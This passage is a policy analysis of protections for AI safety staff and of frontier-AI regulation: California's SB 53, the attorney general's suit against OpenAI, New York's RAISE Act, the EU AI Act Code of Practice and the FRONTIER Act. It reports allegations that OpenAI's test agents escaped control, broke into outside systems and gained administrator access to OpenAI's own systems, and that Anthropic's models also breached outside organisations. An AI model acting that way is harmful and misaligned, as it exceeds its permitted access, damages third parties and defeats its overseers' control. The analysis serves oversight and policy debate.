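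Sophie Luskin (2025) welcomed the secure reporting channel and the duty to tell employees their rights, but judged the whistleblower protections inadequate.

### A researcher who talks to METR

Suppose a safety researcher learns that nobody is monitoring a dangerous training run. She tells an evaluator from METR, and her employer fires her for it. She is probably a covered employee under SB 53, and the missing monitoring may well be a specific and substantial danger. But on a plain reading of the law, the conversation is not protected, because METR is neither the attorney general nor a federal authority, it has no authority over her, and its staff do not work for her employer. This interpretation does not come from a court ruling, but it agrees with Charlie Bullock's view of California law.

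The table applies the same reading to other people she might tell.

| Recipient | A catastrophic danger that breaks no law | A violation of SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general or a federal authority | Protected | Protected |
| Her manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate | Protected | Protected |
| Office of Emergency Services | Not listed | Probably protected by the general whistleblower law |
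| METR or another private evaluator | Not listed | Not listed |
| A journalist | Not listed | Not listed |

Her lawyer could reply that the legislature told courts to interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes. An embedded evaluator with a company computer and employee-like access is also a little like a colleague with authority to investigate. A court might accept this argument, but it would have to treat a METR employee as an employee of the developer.

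She would have a stronger case if she had also told the attorney general. If she could show that this report contributed to her dismissal, her employer would have to prove that it would have dismissed her for the METR conversation alone. If the company promised evaluators access in its framework and managers punish staff for providing that access, the company may have broken its own framework. The law would protect her if she reported that to the attorney general.

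The same distinction could matter for the researchers OpenAI dismissed. Balesni says he discussed his worries about less readable models with a board member and a senior executive. Those conversations might qualify for protection even though contacts with METR or Greenblatt do not. He would need to show that the conversations contributed to his dismissal and that he was reporting a specific danger from OpenAI's activities, which is harder to show than that he favoured a different research policy. OpenAI denies that it fired him for raising safety concerns.

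There are reasons to limit the list to officials and people inside the company. Under SB 53, officials must strongly consider trade secrets and security before they pass a report to another part of government, and the reports are exempt from public records requests. The law places no such duties on private groups, and an employee could use a broad exception to excuse leaking to people close to a competitor. But METR's staff may be better able than the attorney general's lawyers to tell whether a strange training result is dangerous. The legislature could protect disclosures to evaluators whom the developer has already let in and who have agreed to keep its secrets. Management would then find it harder to punish staff for speaking to evaluators it had invited.

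### The complaint against OpenAI

Bonta filed his suit in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. It is the first by a state specifically over cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents, according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office attributes the Hugging Face attack to a culture at OpenAI that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability."

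In support, the complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control, but deliberately removed or left out the safeguards it uses in released models. In the weeks before the attack, the complaint alleges, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. By its own account, OpenAI learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and went ahead with tests despite evidence that its security was inadequate.

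If these allegations are true, they show poor control over dangerous tests. They are weaker evidence of motive, because a company can be careless without having chosen growth over safety. Evidence that managers had overruled safety staff's warnings for commercial reasons would support Bonta's claim about culture much better. The complaint quotes current and former employees on the danger of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control," but they are warning about where AI is heading rather than describing how OpenAI made a particular decision.

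The complaint also describes attacks on code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases with sensitive health information. In another case, a swarm of agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems. Bonta says the company recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

In his public statement, quoted by Mint, Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents." IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that this is OpenAI's own count of losses of control, not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. Some of the cases may have been trivial, but even those would interest a regulator, since a pattern of small failures could have revealed the weakness in OpenAI's monitoring before July.

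### The dispute over subpoenas

After opening a formal investigation, Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). OpenAI said it looked forward to working with his office and would provide information. Seven weeks later he sued the company, accusing it of obstructing the investigation.

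Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that, by his account, the company instead sent "a smattering of publicly available information," blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. Seven weeks is a short time to produce records on more than 80 incidents, but a list of known incidents should be easier to produce than every document about them. The company may also have had legal reasons for some redactions.

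The dispute shows that a legal power to demand information does not guarantee getting it. METR saw OpenAI's records only because OpenAI agreed to show them. Bonta could demand records without OpenAI's consent, but OpenAI still controlled them, and he might need a court's help to get them. Safety staff could tell him what to ask for. A demand for the log of a named training run is harder to answer with a blog post than a request for information about incidents.

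The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office has invited anyone with relevant information to contact it. Because SB 53 names his office as a recipient, OpenAI may not punish a safety researcher who responds if she has reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals a violation of the law or a qualifying danger. Employees outside the safety team could rely on the general whistleblower law, which also protects those who give evidence of legal violations to a public body conducting an investigation. Employees who fear retaliation may still stay silent, because a right to sue does not guarantee that they will keep their jobs or find new ones in a small industry.

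The state has its own financial reason to be lenient. The Los Angeles Times cites a report that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money has helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, but the state's dependence on this money could still affect how hard it presses for changes that would slow the company down, or how strictly a later attorney general applies the law.

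### Two older laws and what they could achieve

The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute, and IBTimes UK describes the same two claims. SB 53 is therefore not a separate claim in the suit. The state might still rely on an SB 53 violation indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, which can include violations of other laws. The complaint's opening paragraphs do not mention SB 53.

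The unfair competition claim concerns both allegedly misleading statements about the safety of OpenAI's testing and its agents' unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. For the nuisance claim, Bonta has to show harm to a community or a considerable number of people. He argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

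These older laws avoid some of SB 53's limits. Bonta does not have to show that the attack meets the narrow definition of a critical safety incident, and the nuisance claim covers testing and training as well as released products. But neither law contains a standard for testing a frontier model. A judge would have to hear competing experts and decide what was safe enough, and OpenAI could argue that it has already fixed the faults behind the July attack.

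Bonta wants court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices, return money or property gained through unfair competition, and surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct. He is also asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the penalties would total $400,000, which is less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation. The total would be much higher if the court counted misleading statements separately for each user who relied on them.

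The court orders could matter more for safety staff than the money. A judge could require OpenAI to keep safeguards on during dangerous tests, which would give its safety team a legal reason to refuse an unsafe run. The order could also require an outside monitor, like Little Harbor at Millstone, that employees could speak to in confidence. This is only a possibility, and none of the remedies reported so far specifically concerns how OpenAI treats employees.

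OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Pusateri's objection has some merit, since Anthropic has also disclosed that its models breached outside organisations, but it does not rebut the claim that OpenAI misled the public about its own testing. It also points to a weakness of regulating by lawsuit, which is that an order against OpenAI would not bind Anthropic or Google. A ruling against OpenAI could still make its competitors more careful, because the laws behind the suit apply to other companies that do business in California. But those competitors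 would have to guess what a court would require of them, and any guidance from a court might come years after the models it concerned.

### New York's RAISE Act and the federal bill

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes a similar approach to disclosure. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Her office's announcement said that large developers would have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred, compared with California's usual 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and $3 million is about 24 minutes' revenue for a company with annual revenue of $65 billion.

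The RAISE Act also creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, which could give the state more expertise than an attorney general's office usually has. But the act lacks whistleblower protections like those in SB 53, so employees in New York have to rely on the state's general labour law, which covers reports to supervisors and public bodies about legal violations or substantial and specific dangers to the public. That law probably would not protect a researcher who spoke only to METR either.

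The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would protect AI workers across the United States. It would cover contractors and former employees too, whether or not they work on safety. They could report legal violations, security vulnerabilities, or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. A worker who faced retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, as nuclear workers can, and later go to federal court. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay.

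This would help the engineer outside the safety team, and it would also cover employees who work for the same company in another state. The bill protects reports to federal officials, Congress and people inside the company with authority to act. Like SB 53, it does not protect reports to private evaluators. Congress is not known to have passed the bill. Unless it passes by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

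## The European Union: rules on safety resources and responsibility

California and New York let a developer decide how much money, staff and computing power its safety team gets. The European Union comes closer to regulating this. Developers that signed its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice have promised to give appropriate resources to the people who manage risk. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine developers that break the AI Act, the law behind the Code. The Act covers any company that puts a model on the EU market, including American and Chinese companies.

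### The Act and the Code

The Act gives every developer of general-purpose AI some duties, and adds more for models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to break its safeguards, and must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that an open licence does not exempt a model with systemic risk, but that models already on the market in August 2025 have a transition period.

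Independent experts drafted the Code to describe one way of meeting these duties, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Developers may show compliance by other means, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code's objectives, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, state that signing does not prove compliance. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these developers, could therefore find a signatory in breach of the Act. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act.

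The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Arab 48 reports that the signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI said in July 2025 that it would sign only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, according to GPAI Safeguards, a compliance website. Meta must satisfy the AI Office in some other way, and the Code's promises about resources and retaliation do not cover its safety staff.

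### Who answers for the risk

The safety chapter, available in full as Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to assign responsibility for risk at every level of the company. In one arrangement that meets this requirement, a board committee or independent body oversees risk management, and the executives who run research and products manage the risks their work creates. Another executive with no responsibility for research or products, such as a chief risk officer, monitors them. An internal auditor or similar person tells the board whether the system works.

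The separate risk executive partly addresses a weakness at OpenAI, where the leaders who can stop a release are also responsible for revenue. But the chapter does not give this executive a veto. When Stelling and colleagues scored twelve safety frameworks, the median score for documenting such a post was zero, and only Anthropic described a similar position in detail.

Signatories also promise to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. On paper this goes further than Anthropic's current policy, which contains no general duty to pause. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. It must justify them, include a safety margin and tell the AI Office how it decided to proceed. A safety team can therefore cite written criteria when it objects, but management can make those criteria lenient.

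### Staff, money and computing power

The chapter requires a signatory's leadership to monitor whether the people responsible for risk have enough staff, money, information and computing power. These resources must be appropriate to the risk, but the chapter sets no percentage, whereas OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team named a figure.

The rules for teams that test models are more precise. These teams must have adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and enough computing power to repeat tests. They also need engineers who can fix faulty tests, since a fault can make a model look less capable than it is. The chapter gives at least 20 business days as an example of appropriate testing time for most risks and methods. This is not a strict minimum, but the AI Office can compare a company's schedule with it. Such a benchmark would have made OpenAI's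 reported cut in testing time easier to judge.

When a signatory puts a model on the market, it must send the AI Office a Model Report with almost no redactions. The report can arrive up to 15 business days late if the company has sent an interim version and the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. The report must describe the testing teams' access and resources, so the regulator should be able to see a shortage of time or chips. But the company writes the report, and the chapter does not require the safety team to confirm it. Outside evaluators may describe their own resources directly to the AI Office, and letting internal teams do the same would make the reports more reliable.

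### Retaliation and risk culture

Signatories must promote a "healthy risk culture." The chapter's examples include letting staff challenge decisions, rewarding them in ways that discourage excessive risk-taking, and using anonymous surveys to check whether they feel comfortable raising concerns. Another is not retaliating against anyone who shares information about systemic risks with the authorities and reasonably believes it to be true. Retaliation includes negative evaluations as well as dismissal, so it would cover the kind of rankings that worried the expert panel at Boeing. The protection also extends beyond safety staff, unlike the special protection in California's SB 53.

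However, these are only examples of what a healthy culture looks like, and a company could argue that it has one without meeting all of them. The EU also has a general whistleblower directive, but the experts who led the drafting of the chapter considered existing protections limited and asked the AI Office to create its own reporting channel, which it has since done. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the AI Office's Whistleblower Tool keeps submissions confidential.

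### Outside evaluation and its exceptions

Before release, signatories must have qualified outside evaluators test the model for systemic risks. The evaluators must not depend on the company financially or operationally. The company can skip outside testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment. The company must know that comparison model in detail, so a rival's closed model would not normally qualify.

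A company can also go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched early and found nobody qualified. It must explain the failed search to the AI Office and allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This exception could matter, since even METR has struggled to hire enough researchers.

After release, the company must give some independent evaluators free access to its most capable models and to versions with fewer safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the chapter's rules, and it normally cannot delay their findings for more than 30 business days. These rules cover only models on the market, so they would not let Transluce publish its results on OpenAI's internal models.

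### How rivals can affect the rules

The chapter has no clause like OpenAI's that lets a company adjust its safeguards after a rival releases a dangerous model. The closest provision exempts a signatory from the security rules for a model once a more capable one is available for anyone to download. This makes some sense, because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. But downloadable models are close enough in capability to the leading ones that a leading model could lose the protection of the security rules within months of its release.

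Rivals also influence the general standard, since the chapter defines best practice by what developers of these models accept. The chapter often requires the state of the art instead, which limits how far careless companies could lower the standard. A company might still refer to its rivals in its own criteria for acceptable risk. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, which could weaken standards across the industry. The chapter does not expressly forbid such comparisons, though the AI Office receives each signatory's unredacted framework and could object.

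### What the Commission can do

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the Commission's main powers. The Commission can demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself or have experts do so, and order a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. Before it issues an order, it usually holds a structured dialogue in which the company can offer commitments, and the Commission can make these binding. A company could, for example, offer a fixed share of computing power for safety work. If the Commission made that commitment binding, management could not quietly reduce the safety team's share.

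The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, which is 600 times SB 53's maximum for one violation. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

Suppose that following the rules would delay a release by a month and cost the $20 billion company a tenth of that month's revenue, about $167 million. If any fine were the maximum, breaking the rules would save money on average only if the chance of being fined were below about 28 percent. Actual fines may be much lower, but the Commission has imposed large penalties on American companies before, including €890 million on Google in July 2026 under a different law, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

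The Commission can also fine a developer for refusing access to a model or for giving a misleading answer to an information request. A company that described an understaffed safety team as well resourced in such an answer would therefore risk a fine if someone could show that the description was false.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first information requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two sets, one about safety, outside evaluation and the monitoring of released models, and the other sent to more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August and adds that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions.

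The Commission took a sharper tone on 11 September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could restrict or even recall models in extreme cases. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's Astra, Cornelißen reports. The Commission was also building secure test environments so it would not have to rely only on what companies told it, according to etailment.

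Incident reporting has been uneven. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported its agents' use of a wiki site, but Regnier would not say when the report had arrived, according to Cornelißen. The timing matters because the Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning of their model's involvement, and OpenAI had reportedly known about the wiki incident for longer. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report on its agents' attack in May on RubyGems, a platform for sharing software (*EXCLUSIF : OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The lack of a report may not have been a violation, because the Act does not clearly define how serious an incident must be.

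In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their agents' attacks. The Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, though some outlets called the request an investigation. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to models still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market. On that view, the Act would cover the attack on Hugging Face but would have offered little to a researcher who objected to the test beforehand.

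The AI Office sent the two companies more questions on 6 November. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that it asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had reports but no full picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

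Ten days later, the AI Office briefed the Act's Advisory Forum on its enforcement work and on the automation of AI research (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 2 December, a ban on AI systems that create non-consensual intimate images took effect. The Commission sent requests to Google, Apple and Meta that day, but under the Digital Services Act rather than the AI Act (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*).

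By early December the Commission had apparently not fined any developer or restricted any model under its new powers. None of the questions reported so far concerned how companies staff their safety teams or treat the people in them.

### Models used only inside the company

Safety staff often object to a model long before its release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines whether the EU rules, two state laws and a federal bill (the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act) cover models before release.

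The AI Act mainly regulates models on the market, but one of its recitals counts a model as on the market once the developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service, which can include the developer's own use. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act probably covers most models in regular internal use. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but they argue that this exemption should not cover models that speed up commercial AI development. No court has tested this reading. It also depends on use within the EU, so a model used only by employees in San Francisco might fall outside the Act.

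| | Does it cover internal use? | What the regulator receives |
|---|---|---|
| EU Act and Code | Probably, if the use is in the EU | The company's general framework and incident reports; a detailed Model Report only once the model is on the market |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, but it does not define "extensive" use | Regular risk summaries and incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, with the same undefined term and a link to New York | Similar summaries and reports, plus registration of large developers |
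| Federal bill | Partly; its ban on non-compliant deployment covers only release outside the company | Code, training data and model weights, if the regulator asks |

The federal bill would give officials the most information, but they would first have to know which company to ask. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could use a powerful model internally for years without the regulator finding out, unless an employee reported it.

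Internal models also change continuously. A company might assess a model in January, then train it further every day on the company's code and connect it to new tools. Each change could be minor, but by March the model might be able to do much more. The Code requires a new assessment when changes materially undermine the earlier case for safety, but the company decides when that has happened. The state laws require a summary about every three months, but not the underlying test data. Employees who work with the model would probably notice the change first.

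The Code does require a Model Report to say how a company has used the model to develop or test other models. But Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that neither the Code nor SB 53 specifies what companies must disclose about internal use. They suggest disclosing how long models work without human guidance, what share of changes to the training process an expert reviews, and how employees can report incidents. Companies could give sensitive details to regulators in confidence. These disclosures would help a regulator notice an unmonitored model, but they do not include the safety team's size or budget.

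### Watching San Francisco from Brussels

The AI Office can learn much about staffing from documents. Signatories must record key risk management decisions and show these records on request. The AI Office could also ask for staff numbers, records of computing use and the results of staff surveys, then compare the answers over time. After the disputed report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, for example, the AI Office could have asked who was doing the team's work. A company might reply that the Act does not require a particular level of staffing, but that would be an awkward argument for a signatory to make.

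How a company treats its staff is harder to judge from a distance. Cornelißen lists powers concerning information and models but doesn't mention interviewing employees, as Little Harbor did at Millstone, or stationing officials inside a company. A Model Report could accurately describe a safety team's budget even if the team's members were afraid to use their reporting channel.

The AI Office may also have too few staff for closer supervision. In 2025 the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They praised its employees but said urgent deadlines left nobody free to follow developments in frontier AI. The AI Office has since gained a lead scientific adviser and a panel of 60 independent experts, according to Verdict. These experts should help it assess models, but judging whether a researcher lost her job for raising a concern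 requires different skills.

The Whistleblower Tool could make distance less of a problem, because a researcher in San Francisco can use it without waiting for an inspector. But SB 53 does not name the AI Office as a recipient of reports, so that law probably would not protect her if her employer found out and dismissed her. Dismissing her might break the company's promise under the Code, and the Commission could raise this with the company, but the Code does not give her a right to sue. It is also doubtful that the EU's whistleblower directive would help an employee in California.

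She would be safer if she also reported the danger to California's attorney general, but the information might not reach Brussels. SB 53 lets the state share such reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, and does not mention foreign regulators.

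## Licensed private verifiers: the FRONTIER Act and state audit laws

The EU's AI Office may have too few people who understand frontier AI, and a new American agency would probably have the same problem. Several US lawmakers want private organisations to check AI developers under a government licence. These verifiers would have a stronger position than the evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, because the largest developers would have to let one in. But in most of the proposals, the developer would still choose and pay its verifier.

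### From regulatory markets to a federal bill

Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). Clark, then at OpenAI, later co-founded Anthropic, and Hadfield also co-wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They argued that governments know too little about AI and move too slowly to write detailed rules, while companies that regulate themselves have too little reason to be strict. Under their proposal, the government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators that promise to achieve them. Each developer would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and any that missed the government's targets would lose its licence.

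Competition could also produce lenient verifiers, so the scheme works only if the government can tell good verifiers from bad ones. In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) objects that the government would have to develop and run its own tests to do this, which would duplicate the verifiers' work. The objection is strongest for catastrophic risks, because a government can count car accidents every month, but a verifier could approve dangerous AI models for years before a disaster exposed its mistakes.

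LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea's later history. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, developed a version called "private governance", and the nonprofit Fathom turned it into model legislation. Virginia has told a state commission to study the approach. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in Congress as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party.

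### Who licenses, hires and pays

As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce. The Under Secretary would license private verifiers and have 180 days to write the rules for them. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would correct problems.

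Only a "very large" developer would need a verifier, meaning a company that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. The developer would "retain" the verifier, so it could choose any licensed organisation willing to take the job. The Under Secretary would write rules on conflicts of interest and could require verifiers to disclose who funds them, but the bill does not have the government assign or pay them. It also has no equivalent of the ban on follow-up work that the NRC accepted in Little Harbor's contract at Millstone.

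Once hired, the verifier would continuously assess whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate. Its work would also cover models the developer uses only internally. The developer would have to give the verifier prompt access to unredacted records, systems and staff, and could impose only narrow security rules to protect its secrets. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, by contrast, lets OpenAI decide in advance which employees Apollo may talk to freely.

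The verifier would report at least every six months, to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. Several deadlines would follow:

- Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier what it has done or will do about the recommendations.
- Within another seven days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary the main findings and the verifier's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

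If new information invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have seven days to send a supplemental report. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for example to check whether a verifier's findings can be reproduced.

A developer could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day for failing to hire a verifier, obstructing it or missing these steps. The bill sets no such fine for rejecting the verifier's recommendations. The developer could reply that it disagrees, receive an opinion that its response is inadequate, forward that opinion to the Under Secretary and go ahead. The Under Secretary's rules might make some corrections compulsory, but the clause that allows this is in a list of rules about verifiers and may apply only to them. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which California leaves to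 the companies, so much would depend on how strict those requirements were.

### What counts as adequate

The verifier would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. A model could meet this standard even when further testing would clearly be worthwhile. Suppose a model's expected benefits are worth $50 billion and its expected catastrophic harm is $10 billion. Another month of testing would cost $1 billion and cut the expected harm to $5 billion, a net gain of $4 billion. The model would pass without that month because its expected benefits already exceed its expected harm. A safety team that wanted the extra month would get no support from a verifier who applied the definition literally.

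The definition also favours the optimists in a company, because sales forecasts and hopes for new medicines can make the benefits look very large. Safety staff are usually experts in the risks but not the benefits, so management could accept all their findings and still claim the model passes.

### How a verifier loses its licence

The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence if the verifier's plan was misleading, if it failed to follow the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, if it lost its independence, or if technology made its methods obsolete. Most importantly, a verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to have adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the fault and recommended a sufficient correction that the developer failed to carry out.

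This gives a verifier a reason to put warnings in writing, since a written record of them protects its licence. Fathom praises the bill for holding verifiers accountable for how their work performs in practice. However, the threat of losing a licence is weak if serious failures are rare. A lenient verifier could collect fees for years before anything went wrong, while a strict one might lose its client at the next renewal.

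The bill also protects licensed verifiers from most lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim could sue only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. Sponsors could reasonably fear that no organisation would accept the work if one mistake could bankrupt it. With this immunity, however, a merely careless verifier would risk its licence and reputation but very little money.

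### The Commerce Secretary's emergency order

If a verifier decided that inadequate safeguards posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary, but not the verifier, could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. An order to do so would also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs.

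The first order would be provisional and last up to 45 days. Before issuing it, the Secretary would normally have to let the developer respond and fix the problem, but could skip this step if the danger was too urgent. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would need written findings and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made new findings. Courts could review it, but filing a lawsuit would not suspend it.

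Disobeying an order could bring a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day. A company with annual revenue of $65 billion takes in about $178 million a day, so it might treat a single fine as a cost of business. The criminal penalty is harder to treat that way, because anyone who wilfully violated the order, or directed others to, could go to prison for up to ten years.

The government would have to prove the danger at the start and again every 90 days. The NRC had a similar task at Davis-Besse, where it had to justify stopping a running reactor on uncertain evidence, and it negotiated instead. The Secretary also serves the president and could refuse to act on a verifier's referral. Recent events at the Commerce Department, which would decide whether to suspend a leading American company's most valuable product, give some reason for concern. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau,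 Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Commerce agents spent months investigating a major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and the report does not show that it gave in to pressure.

### Trahan's rewrite

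In November Politico reported that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would require more reporting of safety incidents and add disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

The biggest dispute may be over state law. The original bill would stop states from setting their own rules for developers on safety disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. Trahan's rewrite would override only state laws less strict than the federal one.

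This matters for safety staff because the original bill has no section on retaliation. Its ban on state rules does not mention whistleblower protection, so California's protections would probably survive. But if the bill cancelled the duties that SB 53 imposes on developers, employees could no longer usefully report breaches of those duties to the state attorney general. Employees would still be protected for reporting a specific and substantial danger.

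The House referred the bill to two committees in July and is not known to have voted on it. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats. They would still need some Republican votes to end debate on most bills in the Senate, and many more to override a veto by President Trump. Without Obernolte's support, Trahan could therefore lose other Republican votes too, even if her version gives more to safety staff and the states.

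### Illinois, Connecticut and California

Illinois became the first state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The whistleblower rules start on 1 January 2027 and the audits a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Only the state attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

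The Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a company follows its framework, which the company writes itself, as in California. The audit could help a safety team whose management had quietly broken a commitment in the framework, but it would not help a team that wanted more testing than the company had committed to.

Connecticut created a multi-year pilot scheme in spring 2026. LawAI reports that the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers, and that their certification would help a company in court without fully protecting it from liability. A developer would therefore have a financial reason to get certified, but also a reason to prefer a verifier that certifies easily.

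California's SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026, as Chapter 179 of that year's statutes, according to the legislative history in LegiScan's *Legislative Research* and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). LawAI writes that the bill failed this session, but it may have had the original proposal in mind. Under an early version, courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if a licensed private body had certified its model. Lawmakers removed that presumption and later dropped a proposed state commission on AI standards.

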